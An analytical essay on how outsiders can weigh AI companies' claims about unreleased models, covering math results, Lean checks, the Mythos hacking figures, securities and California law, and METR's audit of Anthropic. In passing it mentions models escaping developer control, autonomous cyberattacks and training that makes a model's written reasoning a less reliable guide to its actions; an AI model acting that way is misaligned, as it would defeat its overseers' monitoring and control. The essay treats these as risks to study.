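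A forecast that departs from the public trend is much stronger evidence than one that follows it, provided that nobody selects it after the outcome is known. If twenty people each make an independent prediction with a 10% chance of coming true, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will be right. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI meets both conditions, because the company made it publicly in advance and it was far more aggressive than METR's trend. Its success would still have another possible explanation, since a company that always expects fast progress will be right whenever progress is fast.

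Inside knowledge should help most with short-term forecasts, because a company's internal models and plans are a guide to its next few months but not to the next decade. Amodei's 90% forecast covered three to six months, concerned a number his own company could measure, and began with "what we are finding". If it referred to Anthropic, it came true a year late even though he had nearly every advantage an insider can have.

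Greenblatt would like Anthropic to make more forecasts like this one, covering the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for judging whether they came true. He worried that criticising Amodei for one of the few he had made would discourage others. The risk is real, because executives can avoid missed forecasts by not giving dates. Outsiders learned more about Amodei's judgement from his failed forecast than they have learned about Altman's from his claim to know how to build AGI.

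## Claims about unreleased models that were later checked

Outsiders can check a claim about an existing model much sooner than a forecast if the company shows them the model or some of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic did this, to very different degrees, for four claims they made in 2025 and 2026.

| Claim | Evidence that came with it | Who could check, and how long it took | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
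| July 2025: an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Written proofs, marked by three former medallists | Any mathematician could read the proofs within days | The result, but outsiders could not confirm how the model worked |
| October 2025: GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems | Named problems | The mathematician who keeps the list did so within days | The solutions existed, but GPT-5 had found them in old papers |
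| April 2026: Claude Mythos was so good at hacking that Anthropic withheld it from general release | Anthropic's own test results | Selected organisations could at once; the public had to wait about two months for a successor | A real jump in ability, though one headline figure shrank on a harder test |
| October 2026: an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems | 722 manuscripts, about 45% with computer-checkable proof code | Anyone with the skill and a computer; the first errors surfaced in a day | Nearly everything so far; OpenAI withdrew three papers |

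### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Math Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Fewer than 9% of human contestants do as well, according to Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Wei, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model was tested in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and that it read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

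OpenAI put the proofs online, so other mathematicians could mark them too. Wei said that three former medallists had graded them independently and agreed on every score. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected because these graders had not followed the contest's official marking guidelines. This mattered because the model had solved five of the six problems for 35 points, the minimum for gold, so losing one point would have meant silver.

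OpenAI had also announced early. The organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, Edwards reports. Google DeepMind had the contest's graders mark its answers and announced its own gold two days after OpenAI. A year before, its systems had solved four of the six problems and taken silver, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). DeepMind's result made OpenAI's more believable because it showed that a language model could reach this level in the summer of 2025. By December 2026 the dispute over marking had faded, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) mentions both golds as fact.

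Wei's proudest claim was that OpenAI had reached this level without a narrow method built for the task. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had set out only a few months earlier to train a model that could think by itself for hours. If the method was general, OpenAI could expect similar gains in other subjects, which would matter much more than a medal. But the proofs could not confirm this, because a general model's proof looks the same as a specialized model's. The Decoder noted that nobody outside the companies knew what approach either had taken.

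The proofs could not show that a model had written them, since any of the three graders could probably have solved the same problems. Listeners had to trust OpenAI on that point, and most did. This was reasonable, because a fraud would have required several people to keep quiet, and weak mathematical performance by the company's next models would have exposed it.

### Ten Erdős problems with known solutions

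In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists these problems and marks which are still open. GPT-5 had been available since August, so Weil was claiming a new ability for a model the public already had.

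Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions to the problems. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Weil deleted the post and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the mistake. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

The proofs in those papers were presumably correct, but checking them would not have shown whether GPT-5 had discovered them. A claim that a model has solved an open problem is also a claim that nobody had solved it before, and only someone who knows the literature can check that.

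Weil probably believed what he wrote, since someone who knew the truth and wanted to lie would be unlikely to choose a claim that Bloom could refute in days. The economic models of cheap talk don't cover cases like this, in which a senior executive misunderstood what his own company's product had done.

Bloom could correct him because his claim was specific. If he had written only that GPT-5 was starting to contribute to research mathematics, Bloom would have had nothing to correct, and the claim would have been defensible. Finding a forgotten paper can save a researcher months, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, was among those who saw the episode as a sign that AI was useful.

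### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but, because of its hacking abilities, let only selected organisations use it. Everyone else had to rely on the company's own documents, mainly the system card, a technical report that companies publish with a new model.

One comparison from those documents travelled widely. Anthropic had asked its models to turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 1% of the time and Mythos 72% of the time. Critics called it selective to quote these figures alone, for two reasons:

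- The models attacked an imitation of Firefox 147 that lacked some of the real browser's most important defences.
- Mythos nearly always used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic took those two away, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

The critics were right that 72% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos could break into an up-to-date browser. But Anthropic had also published the 4.4%, so the criticism better fits people who repeated only the first number. The two figures also measure different things. An attacker needs only one usable bug, and the 72% suggests that Mythos could usually exploit a good one when it was available, while the 4.4% suggests that it seldom succeeded with the remaining bugs.

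Outside researchers also used much smaller models that anyone can download to find many of the same software flaws. This weakens the claim that Mythos was far ahead of other models, though how much depends on the help the smaller models had. Finding a flaw is much easier for a model that is shown the right few lines of code than for one that must search an entire program.

Some critics suspected that the model was not ready for sale and that Anthropic was advertising it ahead of its share offering. Defenders replied that an advertiser would have left out the mistakes the company admitted in its documents, which no outsider could easily have found. For example, Anthropic had accidentally penalised or rewarded the reasoning a model writes out before answering during training, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

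The general claim that Mythos was a big advance has held up better than the Firefox figure. Anthropic keeps an internal index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its models' scores had risen steadily for two years, and then Mythos made six months' worth of progress in three. Wiblin called the graph of these scores the most shocking in the release. But when Anthropic announced the successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, about two months later, progress over those two months had returned to the old rate. Mythos's size is the most likely explanation for the jump, since it was rumoured to have about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the Opus models before it.

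Anthropic did have a capability surge in April, and its warnings were a reasonable sign of one, but outsiders couldn't tell from them how long it would last. An outsider who concluded from the jump that progress had permanently sped up would have been wrong about at least the next two months.

Once Fable 5 was available, people could compare it with rival models on tests that Anthropic had not designed, and Wiblin cites two. GDPval, which OpenAI created, consists of short tasks from 44 professions. AI graders preferred a human expert's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though human graders might have been harsher on Fable 5. AA-Briefcase consists of a month of office work with thousands of untidy files. Fable 5 ranked first but met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Neither test measures hacking, but the results show that a model's performance can be uneven,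 and that an executive could give different impressions of it by choosing which result to mention.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open mathematics problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems, or about 234, and special cases for another 27%. One 199-page manuscript proves a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of the product.

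OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. Within four days OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI had already warned readers that some results without computer-checkable proofs "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results in computer science and neighbouring fields.

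About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. None of the withdrawn papers had such a proof. The share with finished proofs is slightly lower. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had put 300 main results from the 719 remaining manuscripts into Lean, or about 42%.

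The code does not always cover a paper's main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds about 38 where the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had offered the code as an accompaniment and never claimed that it covered every main result. Some of the code was evidently unfinished.

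### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematicians care about. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

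Someone therefore has to read the statement, and this can be easy or very hard. The statement of the weaker Riemann result takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean requires more than 10,000 lines of definitions.

Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author could not check it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. As of mid-November, people had not finished all these checks on many of OpenAI's papers, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

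Even so, this is far less work than reading the proofs. After Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November, its Lean certificate convinced some experts within two days, although the written explanation exceeds 250,000 pages, as Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

A checked proof is strong evidence because a company without a capable model could hardly produce one. A hired mathematician might supply a single proof, but no team could secretly have written hundreds across most of mathematics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with such a model has a 90% chance of publishing a collection like this and a company without one has a 0.1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 900, which raises a listener's probability that the company has such a model from 10% to 99%. The boast in the earlier example raised it from 10% to only 12.5%.

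The proofs do not confirm other parts of OpenAI's account. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), the company said that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. It published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of these results. A proof alone does not show whether the model found it in one attempt or after a mathematician had steered it for a week, which matters for judging what the model can do by itself.

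A benchmark can be nearly as convincing as a proof if outsiders write the questions, keep them secret until the test, and run it. The company then cannot choose the questions or train on the answers, and a second group can repeat the test. The Olympiad met part of this standard because its problems were new. Anthropic's Firefox test did not, because the two bugs that Mythos relied on were already public.

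### Four times as productive

Another claim about Mythos was that it had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Greenblatt replied, in the title of a post that Wiblin lists, that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if this were true, meaning he would expect AGI much sooner. A gain that large would have consequences, so someone who does not expect them should doubt the gain.

Greenblatt had drawn up a schedule for powerful AI by early 2027, in which engineers would not work four times as fast until some time between June and September 2026. If the fourfold figure meant the same kind of speed, Anthropic was months ahead of that schedule in April. Greenblatt could either accept the figure and treat an outcome he had thought very unlikely as a real possibility, or conclude that "productive" meant something more modest.

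The same speedup can be reported as very different numbers. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes that part ten times as fast. Her work now takes 64% of the time it used to (0.6 + 0.04), so she gets through about 1.6 times as much. She could honestly report a tenfold gain if she meant coding, or a gain of about 60% if she meant her whole job. The company might speed up by even less, because its experiments still have to wait for chips.

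Wiblin reports that an AI researcher told him some tasks that took a year of doctoral work a decade ago now take an afternoon. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, but over the decade it did little more than keep the field moving at the same pace, because the remaining problems had become harder.

Anthropic later published more detailed figures, which have similar weaknesses. Each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, but a company does not need eight times as much code to do the same research. The company also tested whether Mythos could choose better research directions than its staff. It did so 64% of the time in hand-picked cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong, but only 20% of the time where they thought they had chosen well. AI models did the judging. If researchers go wrong in one case out of five (an invented share), Mythos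 would do better in about 29% of all cases.

Outsiders could not settle the fourfold claim by examining Anthropic's products. A fair test would compare what employees did with Mythos to what the same employees would have done without it, and only Anthropic could arrange that. Asking the staff is a poor substitute because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff might well have answered just as enthusiastically if the real gain had been 50%, in which case the likelihood ratio between a 50% gain and a fourfold one is close to 1.

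The return to the old rate of progress after April counts somewhat against the larger figure, because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily during those two months. But this is only one data point, and a shortage of chips could have hidden a real gain. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is better evidence, but it required the company's internal data.

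### How companies choose what to announce

A list of successes means more when the company also gives the number of attempts. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on 9% of them and claimed full solutions to about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. OpenAI published ten results in August, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on a mathematicians' social network, passed on a rumour that they came from about 500 attempts, which would be a rate of 2%. These rates may differ because the problems differed or because the company counted success differently.

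A correct proof of a famous problem shows that the model can sometimes do such work, however many other problems it failed to solve. But the number of attempts matters for predicting what the model will do next. Someone who saw only the 372 successes might expect it to solve the next open problem, although its chance of making even partial progress was about one in eleven.

Companies also choose what kind of claim to make. They publish a proof when they have one, and can make a vague remark when they do not. Two companies could both publish every proof their models find, while one talks of a breakthrough only when it has had one and the other does so every month. After five years, both would have perfect records on their published proofs, because Lean would have rejected a false one. Those records would not help a listener decide which company's next vague remark to believe.

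A company's record of accuracy is more informative when carelessness would have been hard to detect. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean code, and OpenAI could have filled them with plausible nonsense that would have taken months to expose. Readers found few serious errors in the first days, and OpenAI withdrew the three bad papers at once, which is some evidence that it takes care over mathematics. This doesn't show that Altman takes the same care when he talks about AGI, because different people at OpenAI write the two kinds of statement, and nobody can correct him by finding an error in a calculation.

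The Olympiad's date and problems are the same for everyone, but OpenAI saw its result before announcing it. A company whose model had done badly could have said nothing, and outsiders would not have known that it had taken part. Requiring companies to register their models before the contest would partly solve this problem, because the public could learn nearly as much from a missing score as from a published one.

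## Statements made under penalty, under inspection or by staff

Readers could rely on most of OpenAI's October manuscripts without trusting OpenAI, because a computer or a mathematician could check them. Few claims about internal models come with a proof, but a listener can still learn from an unproved claim if it is a *costly signal*, meaning an act or statement that would harm the speaker too much to be worthwhile if it were false. Legal penalties can turn an ordinary claim into a costly signal, because an executive who exaggerates then risks those penalties as well as their reputation.

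Penalties usually deter some true claims as well. In the earlier example, executives boasted on 90% of occasions with a capability surge and 70% of those without one. Suppose a new penalty cuts those rates to 30% and 3%, because cautious lawyers strike out most boasts, true or false. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.29 to 10, so a boast now raises the chance of a surge from 10% to 53%. But listeners hear a boast on only about 6% of occasions, and silence on the rest lowers the chance only to about 7%.

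### Selling shares to the public

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC. The statement's main part is the prospectus that investors read. Four rules limit what the company and its executives can say around that time.

| Rule | What it covers | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act of 1933, section 11 | An untrue statement of a material fact in the registration statement, or the omission of a fact that is required or needed to keep it from misleading | Interviews, blogs and social media posts |
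| Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act | Similar faults in a prospectus or in oral sales talk | Sellers who can show that they took reasonable care |
| Section 5 of the same Act | Offering shares before filing and, after filing, most written offers outside the prospectus | Ordinary product information for customers |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Deliberate or reckless deception connected with buying or selling any security | Honest mistakes and complete silence |

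A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Under section 11, the company must pay even for an innocent mistake, while its directors are liable unless they show that they investigated and had good reason to believe the statement. Suppose investors buy 500 million shares at $100 and the price falls to $60 when a false statement comes to light. They can claim up to $40 a share, or $20 billion, less any part of the fall that the company can attribute to other causes. Executives face no comparable liability for what they say on podcasts.

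The limits on early promotion apply to interviews, because the SEC can treat publicity that raises demand for shares as an offer to sell them. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's shares began trading. Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus, which made the interview subject to section 11, and warned investors that it might have to buy shares back if a court found a violation. SEC Rule 169 lets a company planning its first offering keep publishing factual information for customers, including advertisements, if it did so regularly before. The rule does not cover forecasts. An AI company in this position can therefore keep advertising the models it sells, but its chief executive takes a legal risk by predicting AGI.

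Forecasts get more legal protection once a company is listed. Under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995, investors generally cannot sue over a failed forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering" and companies that do not yet report to the SEC. The same prediction about powerful AI is therefore legally riskier in a first prospectus than on an earnings call a few months later, and it deserves somewhat more weight in the prospectus.

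### Vagueness, boilerplate and silence

Judges, rather than Congress, made the rule that protects vague optimism. They dismiss claims over statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2009, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against JPMorgan Chase partly because almost every investment bank made similar statements about its integrity and risk management. This is close to saying that the statements had a likelihood ratio of 1.

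Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" would be hard to sue over, even if he had put it in a prospectus. It is an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A speaker can be liable if he does not hold the opinion, or if it is misleading because he left out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An AI executive who said he was confident while his research chiefs were telling him that the method had failed would run a similar risk, though outsiders would seldom learn what they had told him.

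Lawyers can reduce these risks most easily by adding warnings. An unnecessary warning costs the company little, while a missing one can cost billions, so a prospectus lists almost every danger anyone can think of. An executive's warning can be a statement against interest when made outside legal filings, but in a prospectus it may only be boilerplate. Investors learn more from a boast that the lawyers left in.

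Even boilerplate risk warnings can expose a company to lawsuits if they are misleading. In 2021 another appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over filings that allegedly described a security failure as a future risk when managers already knew that one had occurred. If a company changes "our models may do this" to "our models have done this", it has probably learned of an actual case.

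Silence is often safer still, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that complete silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. An executive who says nothing about an internal model faces little risk under that rule, but one who describes its strengths may have to mention its weaknesses too. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers leaving out facts that a registration statement must include, but it applies only when a company registers shares.

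### California's rule on catastrophic risk

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage it. The rule covers interviews as well as formal documents. An executive would break it by inventing a danger to advertise a model or by hiding a real danger.

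The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A false denial that a model could do these things would probably count as a statement about catastrophic risk, but a claim like "We know how to build AGI" would not.

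SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, or $1 million in less than 20 minutes. The fine alone would deter few executives, though the publicity might.

Large developers must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so state officials may learn about dangers from an unreleased model while the public hears only what the company chooses to publish.

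### Anthropic's threshold statement

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research, which the company counts as met if it either observes or expects that much speed-up. In an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026, shortly before its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

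This statement is more informative than most remarks in interviews because Anthropic could be liable if its leaders did not expect the speed-up, and the safe harbour does not protect forecasts in an initial public offering. The denial that current models have already crossed the threshold is also informative. If the company's records plainly showed that they had, describing the speed-up as only expected would expose Anthropic to the kind of suit that Alphabet faced.

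The sentence gives no date or size for the speed-up Anthropic expected, and "current models" could mean the models on sale or everything the company had trained. Anthropic's motives were also mixed. Faster progress is good news for people buying shares but may alarm regulators, and leaving the matter out would have been risky because five days earlier METR had published its view that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July. An outsider can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's leaders expected their research to speed up a good deal, but the wording does not establish that it already had.

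### System cards and interviews

SB 53 requires developers to publish certain information with each new frontier model, and they can do so in a system card, which makes the card partly a legal document. A card also gives developers more time than an interview does to state the conditions of each test. In its documents on Mythos, Anthropic reported both the high and the low success rate against Firefox, whereas Amodei qualified his claim about AI-written code only after a follow-up question.

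Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. The tests were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities, though the results were consistent with progress at roughly the usual rate. An executive could honestly mention only the newly solved tasks in one interview and only the usual rate of progress in another, giving the two audiences opposite impressions.

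A system card is still the company's document, even when outsiders contribute to it. When METR (2026) contributed a summary to the card for Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. Companies also usually publish a card when they release the model, so a company that keeps a model for its own use may never publish one.

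Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and discusses one that it calls only "Model 2". In an outside review of the February edition, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

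### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how fast its models were improving. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time researchers held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. The team saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not ask to try those models itself.

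Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was AECI, a composite benchmark score that Anthropic calculates for its models.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
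| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same kind of analysis, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and an engineer's speed is different from the company's rate of progress. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to discount the April claim that Mythos had made employees four times as productive.

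METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, and other factors, such as hiring, would account for the rest. This may explain how Anthropic could say that it had not yet observed a doubling due to AI while METR found that progress had doubled, although both figures are too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2.

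In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024 and still in use, the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist (2024) offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have been getting a one-time gain that OpenAI had already had. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Coding agents could not have caused OpenAI's acceleration, since they were still poor in 2024. Nostalgebraist also points out that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in public benchmark scores. If so, outsiders learned more from inspection about the possible causes, and about whether Anthropic's unreleased models were continuing the trend, than about whether the company had sped up.

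### What the public version left out

METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

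The public sentence was literally consistent with the private estimate but left out its uncertainty. A reader could take it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

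SB 53 would probably not have prohibited this, because the sentence was about the speed of research, METR agreed with Anthropic about the catastrophic risk, and a company whose best estimate was just under 2 could say it had acted in good faith. The episode also fits poorly with the marketing argument, since a company preparing to sell shares had understated its progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers had to take much of the report on trust. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish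 acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

These redactions differ from ordinary silence because readers know that Anthropic withheld something. METR had the right to say where the redactions were and whether its findings depended on them. Readers cannot infer much about the redacted content, since a company would want to hide a useful training method whether its progress had doubled or risen by a third. But they can rely on METR having seen the evidence and still reached its conclusion.

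How far to rely on that depends on METR's independence, which earlier arrangements protected less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. In the November assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its criticism of redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, so METR's finding that Anthropic had understated the acceleration deserves more weight than praise would have.

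### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of evidence on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The usual score is the *loss*. A model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. The loss is the average of

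−log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

so a lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale, and its logarithm is the loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports METR's calculation from this record. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability of a typical correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

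The chart includes an internal model that OpenAI had not released. METR left it out of the calculation, so the sevenfold figure does not depend on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that this model is a further step beyond GPT-6.2. Executives often say they have something better than the public can buy, but here OpenAI gave a figure for one aspect of it.

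Outsiders cannot check the number, because they have neither the test code nor the models as they were before later training. The record is therefore weaker evidence than a Lean proof. But it is precise enough that hundreds of employees would know if it were false, and Pachocki acknowledged that competitors now have a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A company that wanted only to impress investors could have made a vaguer claim and told its rivals less.

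The sharp bend may partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer method split the same passage into 5% fewer tokens, an unchanged model's loss of 0.50 per token would become about 0.53. That increase would offset more than a year of progress at the slow rate and make the earlier period look flatter than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

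A less technical explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that the bend matches what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it already had. From 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate. If much of the recent fall is delayed progress, this average is a better guide to the next few years than the sevenfold figure. A backlog released all at once would still be a capability surge, but outsiders should not expect it to continue.

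Loss also doesn't reflect much of what users notice. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more useful. Most of the improvement came from the second stage of training, which includes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning models. A large fall in loss therefore makes a surge in abilities more likely but doesn't show which ones have improved.

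On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and other developers to publish their own records. Four days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal to use it to set limits. The earlier disclosure had made Anthropic's silence more noticeable, as the theory of unravelling would predict, although Kaplan may have been glad of a reason to publish.

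### What staff told Axios

Employees can describe internal models without waiting for their company's lawyers. Two days after Pachocki's post, Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios on the views of more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They made three main claims about capability and release:

- Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released, and recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.
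- Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely.
- People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The sources also qualified the first claim, saying they did not think any internal model had yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

These people know things outsiders do not, and some have presumably used the models. But Mills does not report how many sources supported each claim, how many worked at each company, or how many had direct access. Two dozen people who had all seen the same internal chart would provide little more evidence than one person who had seen it. "Far more powerful" comes with no measurement, and employees might have used the same words before earlier launches.

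How reporters find sources matters most for the second claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two companies have 10,000 employees between them. There would be 500 people who thought the new models unsafe to release if 5% held that view, and 5,000 if half did. Either group could easily supply 25 sources, so the number Mills found is weak evidence of how common the view is. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

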